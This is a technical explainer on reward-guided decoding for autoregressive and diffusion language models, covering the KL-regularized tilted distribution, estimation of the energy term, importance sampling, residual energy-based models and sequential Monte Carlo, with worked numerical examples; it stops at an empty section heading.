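# Reward-guided decoding by estimating expected exponentiated reward in autoregressive and diffusion language models

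## Rewards, language models and the quantity to be estimated

Reward-guided decoding methods steer a language model toward text that scores well on some measure, without retraining the model. A language model assigns probabilities to texts and writes new text by drawing at random according to those probabilities. Developers often improve such a model by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring function called the reward rates the model's answers and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward-guided decoding instead uses extra computation during generation. It stops at chosen points, compares several partial texts, and continues from those that seem likely to score well when complete.

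One line of work weights each partial text by how well it is likely to end. The weight is the average of exp(reward/λ) over all the ways the model might complete the text, where the constant λ sets how strongly reward counts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this average the energy term in *ETS*. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model, so practical methods estimate it, mostly from sampled completions. They differ in how they draw the samples, how noisy the estimate is and how long it takes.

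### Two ways of building a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model, the dominant kind, writes them from left to right. It takes the prompt and the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The sampler draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the text. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ to a prompt $q$ is therefore a product:

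$$p(y \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

A partial text is a prefix of the answer. Tokens never change once the sampler has drawn them, and an answer of *n* tokens takes *n* sequential runs of the model.

A masked diffusion language model starts from an answer that consists entirely of blanks. The best-known open example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. They trained it by replacing a random share of the tokens in ordinary text, anywhere from none to all, with a special mask token and teaching the network to predict the original tokens. The network therefore learned to fill in texts at every stage of completeness.

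Generation reverses the masking. The user chooses a length, and the sampler starts with an answer made up of that many masks. At each step the network predicts all the masked positions at once, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. If half the positions are still masked and a quarter should be masked after this step under the schedule, the sampler keeps half of the new predictions. A partial text in this kind of model is a sequence that can have masks at any position.

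In theory, the sampler should choose at random which predictions to keep, because the training procedure masked tokens at random. In practice, Nie and colleagues also let it keep the predictions in which the network had the most confidence, a rule they call low-confidence remasking. The distribution of finished texts then depends on both the network and the sampling rule, so "the model's distribution" for a diffusion model has to mean the distribution that the two produce together.

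Filling several positions at once saves time but can produce mismatches. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "she sell", where each word is plausible alone but the pair is wrong. Plain masked diffusion also cannot change a position once it is filled. Newer samplers mask some filled positions again so that the network can correct them. Many systems also generate text in blocks, finishing one by diffusion before starting the next, so the answer can be as long as it needs to be. Some diffusion models use no masks. Google's Gemma Diffusion, for example, starts from random tokens and can revise any of them at any step.

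Diffusion models remain smaller than the leading autoregressive ones, though the performance gap at equal size has narrowed. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (June 2026), Nie, Min and colleagues reported that a retrained 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model of similar size. After instruction training, the diffusion model averaged 67.1 on a slightly different set of benchmarks, against 77.1 for Qwen2.5. They suspect that much of this gap comes from the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 had received and their model had not.

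### What a reward scores

A reward function takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a number. It can be a program that checks something definite, such as whether code passes its tests, or a second neural network that has learned from human judgments which answers people prefer. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score complete answers, from process reward models, which score a chain of reasoning after each step. The energy term needs only an outcome reward model. It scores an unfinished answer based on the rewards that its completions tend to receive.

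Most rewards are proxies for quality. Geuter and colleagues assume a "golden" reward that measures true quality and treat the available reward as an approximation of it. The highest-scoring answer may therefore be a bad one that scores well because of a flaw in the available reward, which is a good reason not to maximize that reward alone.

### The objective and its solution

The standard compromise is to ask for high reward while staying close to the original model. Call that unchanged model the reference model, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and leave the prompt out of the notation. Among all probability distributions $p$ over answers, the goal is to find the one that maximizes

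$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from $p$. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. The constant λ > 0, the reward temperature, is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

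This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation needs nothing beyond the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Write both terms of the objective as one sum, and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\left[r(y) - \lambda \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\lambda \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}.$$

The denominator in the last expression is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let $Z = \sum_y p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ be its sum and define

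$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}.$$

Substituting $Z\,p^*(y)$ for the denominator gives

$$J(p) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $p$, and it vanishes exactly when $p = p^*$. The tilted distribution $p^*$ is therefore the unique optimum, and the best achievable value is λ log Z. Any other distribution falls short of this value by λ times its KL divergence from $p^*$. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) observe in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that maximizing the objective is therefore the same task as sampling approximately from $p^*$.

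The result is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, connects it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, with control theory of the mid-2000s and with later work on reinforcement learning, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models "largely rediscovered these results independently". Faria and Smith (2025) use a Bayesian reading in *Sample, Don't Search*, in which the reference model is the prior belief about the answer, exp(r/λ) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is what a reasoner should believe after combining them. The papers differ in their use of β, which stands for 1/λ in Geuter and colleagues but for λ itself in Faria and Smith and in Rohatgi and colleagues.

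A large λ keeps $p^*$ near the reference model. As λ shrinks toward zero, $p^*$ concentrates on the highest-reward answers that the reference model can produce.

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone trains a model to approximate the best distribution, $p^*$, when it is known in closed form. They answer that the formula gives the relative probability of any particular answer but no practical way to sample one. Reinforcement learning therefore fits a model that approximates $p^*$ and is easy to sample from, while guided decoding tries to sample from $p^*$ directly, one prompt at a time.

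### An example with two openings

Suppose a model answering a mathematics problem chooses opening A with probability 0.8 and opening B with probability 0.2. It then reaches a correct answer with probability 0.1 from A and 0.6 from B. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let exp(1/λ) = 10, so λ is about 0.43. This multiplies the weight of every correct answer by ten and leaves the weight of every wrong answer unchanged.

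| Answer | Reference probability | Times exp(reward/λ) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.286 |
| A, wrong | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.257 |
| B, correct | 0.12 | 1.20 | 0.429 |
| B, wrong | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.029 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1 |

The normalizer Z is 2.8. The chance of a correct answer rises from 0.20 to 0.286 + 0.429, or about 0.71. It stays below 1 because the KL term penalizes divergence from the reference model. The reference model scores 0.20 on the objective because its average reward is 0.20 and its divergence from itself is zero. A model that kept only the correct answers, in their original proportions, would have an average reward of 1 but a KL penalty of about 0.70, for a total of 0.30. The tilted distribution scores 0.45, which is λ log 2.8.

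### From whole answers to single steps

The table lists four outcomes, but a real model has far too many to list. It also builds its answer piece by piece, so generation requires a rule for choosing each piece. This rule can be derived by adding up probabilities in the tilted distribution.

Take an autoregressive model that has written the partial text $x$, and let $x'$ be one possible extension of it. The tilted probability of passing through $x'$ is the sum of $p^*(y)$ over all the answers $y$ that begin with $x'$. Each such answer has reference probability $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x')\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x')$, so

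$$p^*(x') = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x')}{Z} \sum_{y} p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x')\, e^{r(y)/\lambda} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x')\, E(x')}{Z}.$$

The sum that $E(x')$ stands for is the energy term, the average of exp(reward/λ) over the reference model's own completions of $x'$:

$$E(x') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x')}\left[e^{r(y)/\lambda}\right].$$

The same formula holds for $x$. Dividing one by the other cancels Z and leaves the step rule:

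$$p^*(x' \mid x) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x' \mid x)\, \frac{E(x')}{E(x)}.$$

Since $E(x)$ is the same for every extension, it only makes the probabilities add up to one. In an ideal step, the probability of each possible next partial text is therefore proportional to its reference probability times its energy term. Li and colleagues derive the same rule for masked diffusion models, with partly masked texts in place of prefixes.

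In the example, the energy terms of the two openings are

$$E(A) = 0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9, \qquad E(B) = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 1 = 6.4.$$

Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 for A and 0.2 × 6.4 = 1.28 for B. Their sum is 2.8, the same Z as before, because the energy term of the bare prompt is the normalizer. The new probabilities of the openings are 1.52/2.8, about 0.54, for A and 1.28/2.8, about 0.46, for B. A is still slightly more likely, even though its completions are usually wrong, because its reference probability is four times B's, while B's energy term is only about 3.4 times A's.

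Reweighting the opening gives only part of the improvement. If the reference model sampled its opening with the new probabilities and then completed the answer without guidance, it would be correct with probability 0.54 × 0.1 + 0.46 × 0.6, or about 0.33. Applying the rule to the completion too raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.53 after A and from 0.6 to 0.94 after B, which brings the overall probability to 0.71. A method that guides at only a few points gets the full benefit only if it compares finished answers at the last one.

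The energy term is the average of the exponentiated rewards, which can be larger than the exponential of the average reward. Opening B has an average reward of 0.6 and an energy term of 6.4, while an opening whose every completion earned exactly 0.6 would have an energy term of 10 to the power 0.6, or about 4.0. The energy term therefore favors partial texts with a wide spread of outcomes over those with the same average and no spread, and does so more strongly as λ gets smaller.

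A yes-or-no reward permits a simpler variant, which Rohatgi and colleagues treat as a special case. It replaces exp(reward/λ) with the reward itself, so wrong answers get zero weight. The energy term of a partial text becomes its probability of ending correctly (0.1 for A, 0.6 for B), and the tilted distribution becomes the reference model's distribution conditioned on the answer being correct. Under this distribution, openings A and B have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6.

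### Why nobody can add up all the completions

The energy term is a sum over all possible completions, whose number grows exponentially with length. With LLaDA's vocabulary of 126,464 tokens, there are about 16 billion possible two-token continuations and roughly 10^510 possible hundred-token ones. Computing the sum exactly would require a probability from the model and a score from the reward function for each continuation.

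A recursion looks at first like a way out. The energy term of a partial text is the average of the energy terms one step later,

$$E(x) = \sum_{x'} p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x' \mid x)\, E(x'),$$

so one could start from finished answers, where the energy term is just exp(reward/λ), and work back to the prompt. Blondel and colleagues describe a recursion of this type. But it needs a value for every partial text that could occur, and a reward that depends on the whole answer gives no license to merge any of them. They put the cost of the exact normalizer on the order of $V^T$ for a vocabulary of size V and answers of up to T tokens.

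One response is to train a network to predict the energy term, but small errors in its predictions can build up. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which a slight relative error at certain tokens shifts the distribution of finished answers away from the target in proportion to the error times the square root of the length. At that rate, a one-percent error could shift the distribution far from the target over ten thousand tokens. Their result concerns learned predictors, but any estimate that errs in a consistent direction carries the same risk.

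The same paper also explains why the step rule is useful. A sampler can reach the tilted distribution without energy terms by drawing whole answers from the reference model and accepting each with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ). This works well in the two-opening example, where one draw in 3.6 is accepted on average. For longer answers, the number of draws needed can double with every added token, even where a token-by-token sampler with exact energy terms would need computation only roughly proportional to the length. That advantage depends on obtaining the energy terms without too much computation.

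### Estimating from samples

Monte Carlo estimation replaces an average over everything by an average over a random sample. To estimate the energy term of a partial text $x$, let the reference model complete it K times, score the finished answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and compute

$$\hat{E}(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{r(y_k)/\lambda}.$$

The estimate is right on average for any K, but a single estimate can be far off. With three completions of opening B, two of them correct, the estimate is (10 + 10 + 1)/3 = 7.0, close to the true 6.4. For opening A, all three completions are wrong with probability 0.9³, or about 73 percent, and the estimate is then 1.0 instead of 1.9. Otherwise it is 4.0 or higher. The typical error shrinks with the square root of K, so halving it takes four times as many completions. Estimation is hardest when successes are rare and have large weights, and a smaller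 λ makes the weights larger.

Importance sampling makes it possible to draw from one distribution and estimate an average under another. The model that supplies the samples is the proposal model. Each sample gets an importance weight, its probability under the desired distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that opening B has one correct and one wrong completion, and that a faster proposal model finds the correct one with probability 0.3 where the reference model has 0.6. Averaging exp(reward/λ) over its samples without correction would give 3.7 in the long run. The weights are 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the correct completion and 0.4/0.7, about 0.57, for the wrong one, and the weighted average is

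$$0.3 \times 2 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 0.57 \times 1 \approx 6.4,$$

as it should be. The correction works only if the proposal model gives some probability to everything the reference model can write, and it can add a good deal of noise when the two models disagree.

The target can also be the tilted distribution itself, with the reference model as the proposal. The importance weight of an answer is then $p^*(y)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = e^{r(y)/\lambda}/Z$, which contains the unknown Z. Self-normalized importance sampling cancels Z by dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights. Faria and Smith describe the procedure as drawing answers from the reference model, scoring them, exponentiating and normalizing the scores, and using the results as weights in whatever average is wanted. If two of ten answers are correct, and the raw weights are 10 for each correct answer and 1 for each wrong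 one, the weights sum to 28. The correct answers hold 20/28 of the total, or 0.71, which is the tilted probability of a correct answer. The estimate is exact here because the batch has the same proportion of correct answers as the reference model produces on average. With small batches the method errs toward the reference model on average, and with a single answer it has no effect, since that answer receives the entire weight.

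Unequal weights waste samples. The effective sample size says how many equally weighted samples a weighted set is roughly worth:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the ten answers, the effective sample size is 28²/(2 × 100 + 8 × 1), or about 3.8, so ten draws from the reference model are as informative as fewer than four draws from the tilted distribution. If the ten draws are instead openings, eight A and two B, weighted by their exact energy terms of 1.9 and 6.4, the weights still sum to 28 but are less uneven, and the effective sample size is about 7.1. The weights are more even because each energy term averages over completions, but estimating each term requires K completions.

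Two common procedures need only whole answers. Best-of-N draws N answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Soft best-of-N also draws N answers but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ), which is self-normalized importance sampling with a single answer as the output. In the example, best-of-10 returns a correct answer whenever at least one of the ten is correct, which happens 89 percent of the time. Soft best-of-10 returns a correct answer about 63 percent of the time. As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution's 71 percent, while best-of-N approaches 100 percent. This is an advantage for best-of-N as long as the reward measures correctness accurately. When the reward is an imperfect proxy, best-of-N favors high-scoring answers just as strongly, even if they are wrong, and it has no λ to limit this effect,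 only the choice of N.

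## 2020 to 2023: the first formulas for text and for diffusion

The energy term was first used in text generation without a reward. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) tried to make machine-written text more like human writing. An ordinary language model picks one token at a time without looking ahead, so a passage can be plausible at every step but incoherent overall. They added a second network that scores the finished passage as a whole.

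### A fixed language model and a learned correction

An energy-based model gives every text a number, its energy, and makes low-energy texts more probable. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, explains the attraction and the difficulty: such a model can score a whole text at once, but exact sampling and maximum-likelihood training are both intractable. Deng and colleagues made the problem easier by keeping a trained language model fixed and learning only a correction to it. Write $U(y)$ for the learned energy, to keep it apart from the energy term $E(x)$. Their model is

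$$p(y) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{-U(y)}}{Z},$$

which is the tilted distribution with $-U(y)$ in place of $r(y)/\lambda$. They credit earlier work with this form, including a 2018 speech-recognition model by Wang and Ou that used the same training method. Their own additions were ways to measure how well such a model predicts text and to generate from it.

To learn the energy, they trained a classifier to tell human text from the language model's output. It maximizes

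$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathrm{human}} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{U(y)}} + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-U(y)}},$$

where $1/(1+e^{U(y)})$ is the classifier's probability that a human wrote $y$. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the best classifier has $e^{-U(y)} = p_{\mathrm{human}}(y)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. If a passage is four times as likely in human writing as in the model's output, the classifier gives it a probability of 0.8 of being human, and its weight $e^{-U}$ is 4. Multiplying $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by this ratio turns it into the distribution of human text, with Z equal to 1. A real classifier falls short of this, so they still had to estimate Z.

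### The per-token formula and its price

Summing the corrected model over every possible ending gives the probability of the next token:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{-U(y)} \mid y_{\le t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{-U(y)} \mid y_{<t}\right]}.$$

The numerator averages over completions of the text with the new token, and the denominator averages over completions of the text without it. The formula is the step rule for the tilted distribution, with a learned energy in the exponent. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020), a longer journal version, gives the full derivation.

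Deng and colleagues called generating this way "computationally expensive and impractical" and tried it only on a few examples. At each position, they considered only the language model's 128 top-ranked words and sampled 10,000 completions for each, or 1.28 million in total. A 40-token passage would need about 51 million. In one example, where the text so far ended in "a legally binding and", the correction lowered the language model's probability of repeating "binding" from 0.39 to 0.18.

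To generate text, they drew 10,000 whole continuations from the language model, computed the energy of each, and picked one with probability proportional to $e^{-U}$. This is soft best-of-N with a learned energy, and it needs about five thousand times fewer samples than the token-by-token procedure. It can only choose among continuations the language model has already finished. They also restricted the language model to its ten most probable tokens at each step, which improved the pool of continuations but removed the guarantee that the output approaches the corrected distribution as the pool grows.

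### Why the logarithm of an average comes out too low

Researchers usually compare language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each position. Lower is better. Computing it for the corrected model requires the log-probability of human text, $\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - U(y) - \log Z$, and therefore log Z. Since Z is the average of $e^{-U}$ over the language model's own samples, the obvious estimate is

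$$T_n = \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-U(y_i)}\right).$$

The average inside the logarithm is right in the long run, but the logarithm of it is too low. The logarithm's curve flattens as it rises, so an average that happens to be too high raises the result by less than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. Huang and Courville (2019), in *Note on the bias and variance of variational inference*, picture this as the center of mass of points on the curve, which lies below the curve itself. More samples pull the points together and the center of mass up toward the curve. For large *n*, Domke and Sheldon (2018), in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference*, give the size of the bias:

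$$\log Z - \mathbb{E}[T_n] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{2 n Z^2},$$

where *w* is the weight of a single sample. In a perplexity calculation this error flatters the model. An estimate of log Z that is too low makes human text look more probable than it is under the corrected model.

Deng and colleagues dealt with this by computing a second estimate that errs the other way. The bias of $T_n$ is about $a/n$ for some constant *a*. Nowozin, in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, had used a jackknife to cancel it, combining estimates from *n* and from *n* − 1 samples as $nT_n - (n-1)T_{n-1}$. Deng and colleagues doubled the correction:

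$$(2n-1)\,T_n - 2(n-1)\,T_{n-1}.$$

This estimate is too high on average, with a mean of about $\log Z + a/n$, so the averages of the two estimates bracket $\log Z$ once *n* is large enough. $T_{n-1}$ can be computed from the same samples by leaving out each one in turn and averaging the results.

In the two-opening example from the previous section, a sampled answer has weight 10 with probability 0.2 and weight 1 with probability 0.8, so Z is 2.8 and log Z is 1.030. With ten samples, $T_{10}$ averages 0.938 and the doubled correction averages 1.133, so the two averages bracket log Z. The ordinary jackknife averages 1.035, which is closer than either, but it doesn't indicate how much error remains. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) notes that the jackknife also increases variance and no longer guarantees a lower bound.

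The two estimates bracket the true value on average over many runs, but a single pair can miss it. Deng and colleagues also warn that both estimates may stay biased even as the gap between them closes. This could happen if a few rare passages carry much of the total weight and the sample includes none of them.

A sampler that weights candidates by the averages themselves takes no logarithm, so it avoids this bias. The gap $\log Z - \mathbb{E}[T_n]$ is still relevant to such a sampler, because Domke and Sheldon showed that it is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the output of soft best-of-*n* and its target.

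### What the correction gained

The experiments used about 16 billion words of news and about half a billion words of fiction from the Toronto Book Corpus. Each test gave the model a 120-token prefix and had it predict or generate the next 40 tokens. Some energy networks read from left to right, like the language model, while others read in both directions. The ranges in the table are the lower and upper estimates from 100,000 samples.

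| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity, news | Perplexity, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 203 | 17.57 | 18.29 |
| Larger language model | 408 | 15.74 | 16.99 |
| With left-to-right energy network | 203 + 203 | 15.57–15.58 | 16.98–17.00 |
| With two-way energy network | 203 + 125 | 14.61–14.64 | not reported |
| With large two-way network, pretrained on other text | 203 + 355 | 13.97–14.00 | 15.33–15.36 |

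The left-to-right energy network did little better than a larger language model with the same total number of parameters. The clear gains came from networks that could read the passage in both directions, which a model that writes from left to right cannot do. The advantage persisted at 24 layers, where the corrected model reached a perplexity of about 12.4 on news, compared with 13.92 for an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. To check the estimates, Deng and colleagues computed the exact probabilities at the last position, where only one token remains and they could try all 50,096 tokens in the vocabulary. The estimates were close to the exact values there, although the last position is also the easiest one to estimate.

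Human readers saw a smaller difference. For 333 news prefixes, three raters each chose the better of two continuations. The corrected model beat the uncorrected language model on 56 percent of prefixes with the smaller two-way network, 59 percent with the large one, and 53 percent with the left-to-right network, though the last result could be chance. These gains are modest given that the procedure generates 10,000 passages to return one. Real human continuations beat the best corrected model on 55 percent of prefixes.

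Bakhtin and colleagues found that the energy networks gave blocks of random text lower energy than real text, meaning that the classifier rated them as more human. The classifier had learned to recognize patterns typical of one language model's output, and random text has none of them. The combined model avoids this error because the language model gives random text almost no probability. In the tilted distribution, the reference model provides the same protection against similar errors in a reward model. This protection depends on the quality of the language model, however. With a poor one, resampling would take an impractical number of samples to find a good passage. At the extreme, with a uniform distribution over tokens, that number grows exponentially with length.

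### A reward in place of the energy

Deng and colleagues' model uses the exponent only to make text more human-like. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning researchers had been using KL penalties with all kinds of rewards. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) asked what the penalty was for. Without it, the model that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, or on several texts if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

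With the penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which Korbak and colleagues interpreted as a Bayesian posterior three years before Faria and Smith did. Here r/λ replaces the learned −U, so the same per-token formula applies to any preference that can be expressed as a score. Korbak and colleagues did not extend the formula this way. They considered only whole texts and reported no decoding experiments.

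"RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference" argues mainly for separating two tasks that reinforcement learning combines: choosing the target distribution and drawing samples from it. Training a model with a KL penalty corresponds to variational inference, which fits an approximation to the posterior. Methods that intervene during generation correspond to sampling-based inference. The simplest such method discards unacceptable texts and draws again. Each task can fail separately. Generating more completions will reduce the sampling error from a noisy estimate of the energy term, but it won't correct a reward that misses what people want, because the samples will only match the wrong target more closely.

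Korbak and colleagues concede that their account helps little in choosing settings such as λ. It also does not explain why average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in earlier training experiments. The equivalence is still used, however. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof as the basis for steering black-box agents by sampling, and traces it to older work that treats control as inference.

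### Exact guidance in continuous diffusion

The same average also appeared in work on diffusion models for images and robot actions. These models work with continuous numbers. Training adds Gaussian noise to a clean data point $x_0$ to produce $x_t$, with more noise at larger *t*. Generation goes from pure noise to clean data, at each moment following the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. Earlier methods steered generation by adding a second gradient that points toward high-scoring outcomes. In *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that the existing choices for this second gradient did not lead to the intended distribution, and derived the correct gradient.

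Let $q_0$ be the distribution of clean data and let the target be $p_0(x_0) \propto q_0(x_0)\, e^{r(x_0)/\lambda}$. (Lu and colleagues write the exponent as −β times an energy.) Adding the same noise to both distributions gives $q_t$ and $p_t$. Then

$$p_t(x_t) \propto \int q(x_t \mid x_0)\, q_0(x_0)\, e^{r(x_0)/\lambda}\, dx_0 = q_t(x_t)\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r(x_0)/\lambda} \mid x_t\right],$$

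where the last step is Bayes' rule. The expectation runs over the clean points that could lie behind the noisy one, just as the energy term of a partial text runs over its completions. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = \nabla \log q_t(x_t) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r(x_0)/\lambda} \mid x_t\right].$$

The diffusion model already supplies the first gradient on the right, and the second is the exact guidance. Some earlier methods approximated this guidance by training a network to predict the average score of the clean points. Others scored the average of the clean points, which can be a blur that resembles none of them.

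An example with two clean points shows how misleading the average score can be. Suppose one point has r/λ = 4 and the other has 0, and let *p* be the probability, given the noisy state, that the clean point is the one with r/λ = 4. The average score is 4*p*, while the exact quantity is log(1 + *p*(e⁴ − 1)). The last two columns show how fast each rises with *p*, which determines how strongly the guidance pushes toward the higher-reward point.

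| *p* | Average score | Exact value | Push from average score | Exact push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 4 | 14.6 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 | 1.0 |

Exact guidance is strong while the good outcome is still unlikely and weakens once it is nearly certain, whereas guidance by the average score is equally strong throughout. The two can also rank states differently. A state that always leads to a score of 3 has a higher average score than the even gamble (3 against 2) but a lower exact value (3 against 3.3). Exponentiating the average scores does not change how they rank the two states.

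The exact guidance depends on the logarithm of an expectation, so a sampled estimate of it has the bias described above. Lu and colleagues instead trained a network with a method called contrastive energy prediction. Noise is added to each clean point in a batch, and the network is trained to predict from the noisy versions how exp(r/λ) is distributed across the batch. With unlimited data and capacity, the gradient of the trained network equals the exact guidance. In practice, they divided the exp(r/λ) weights by their sum within each batch, which introduces some bias but keeps one extreme score from destabilizing training.

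They tested it mainly on offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to control a simulated robot from recorded behavior alone. On nine locomotion tasks it averaged 86.6, about the same as the 86.3 of the strongest competitor, Diffusion-QL, which chose among 50 candidate actions at each step while theirs generated only one. On six harder maze tasks it averaged 78.3, against 74.2 for the next best method. The systems differed in more than their guidance, so these scores don't show how much the exact formula helped. Two-dimensional toy problems gave cleaner evidence. On these, exact guidance came closer to the target than the approximations did, especially when the score was weighted heavily.

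### What later methods kept

*Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) combined the two lines of work. It applies a residual energy to diffusion language models and trains it with a classifier that separates real text from the text the diffusion model predicts for the same partly masked passage. Li and colleagues cite both this paper and the work of Lu and colleagues as sources for their energy term. Li and colleagues kept the conditional expectation but dropped the trained networks, putting a reward in the exponent and estimating the average from completions sampled during generation. This brings back the computational burden that had stopped Deng and colleagues in 2020. Deng and colleagues had suggested reducing this burden by applying the model to chunks of text instead of single tokens. Comparing a handful of candidates every few dozen tokens takes far fewer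 completions than comparing 128 words at every position.

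## 2024 to 2025: sequential Monte Carlo with estimates of future reward

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) selects among texts while generating them, whereas Deng and colleagues selected among 10,000 continuations only after completing them. SMC grows many partial texts, called particles, in parallel, and at intervals it drops unpromising ones and copies promising ones. When the reward is available only for finished text, the sampler needs an estimate of the energy term for each particle. In 2024 and 2025, researchers working on autoregressive models trained networks to supply that estimate, while those working on diffusion models mostly scored a quick guess at the finished text.

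### Extend, weight, resample

An SMC sampler with *N* particles repeats three operations. It first extends every particle by a token, a sentence or a diffusion step drawn from a proposal model *q*. It then gives each particle an incremental weight. Finally, it resamples by drawing *N* new particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. A particle with twice the average weight is drawn twice on average, and one with a tenth of the average weight is usually not drawn at all. The new particles start the next round with equal weights.

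Let $x_t$ be a partial text after *t* rounds and let ψ(*x*) be the sampler's estimate of the energy term $E(x)$, set to 1 for the bare prompt. The incremental weight is

$$w_t = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{t-1})}{q(x_t \mid x_{t-1})} \cdot \frac{\psi(x_t)}{\psi(x_{t-1})}.$$

The first factor corrects for the proposal model and equals 1 if the sampler draws from the reference model. The second measures how much the estimate ψ rose or fell in this round. In the last round, the actual exp(reward/λ) replaces $\psi(x_t)$. If you multiply the weights along one text, every intermediate ψ cancels, leaving only the correction for the proposal and exp(reward/λ). A bad estimate of the energy term therefore doesn't change the distribution that the sampler approaches as *N* grows, but it does change how many particles the sampler needs to get close.

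In the two-opening example, an average of eight in ten answers from the reference model begin with A, and about seven of those eight are wrong. A sampler that weights only finished texts has to generate all ten in full, whereas SMC can weight the openings first. With the exact energy terms, 1.9 for A and 6.4 for B, resampling changes eight A's and two B's to an average of 5.4 and 4.6, which raises the expected number of correct completions from 2.0 to 3.3. The last round then gives a correct answer a weight of 10/1.9, or about 5.3, after A and 10/6.4, or about 1.6, after B, because the earlier weighting already accounted for B's better chance of leading to a correct answer.

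The saving is small here because there is only one choice to get right. Suppose instead that a prompt contains five such problems and the reward is the number solved. The weights of finished answers to a single problem are worth about 38 percent of their number in effective sample size. Over five problems, that fraction is 0.38 to the fifth power, so 1,000 finished answers are worth about eight. A sampler that resamples after each problem faces only one problem's worth of unevenness at a time, and its effective sample size before each resampling is about 380. (That figure flatters SMC somewhat, because copied particles share their earlier text.)

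### Learning the energy term

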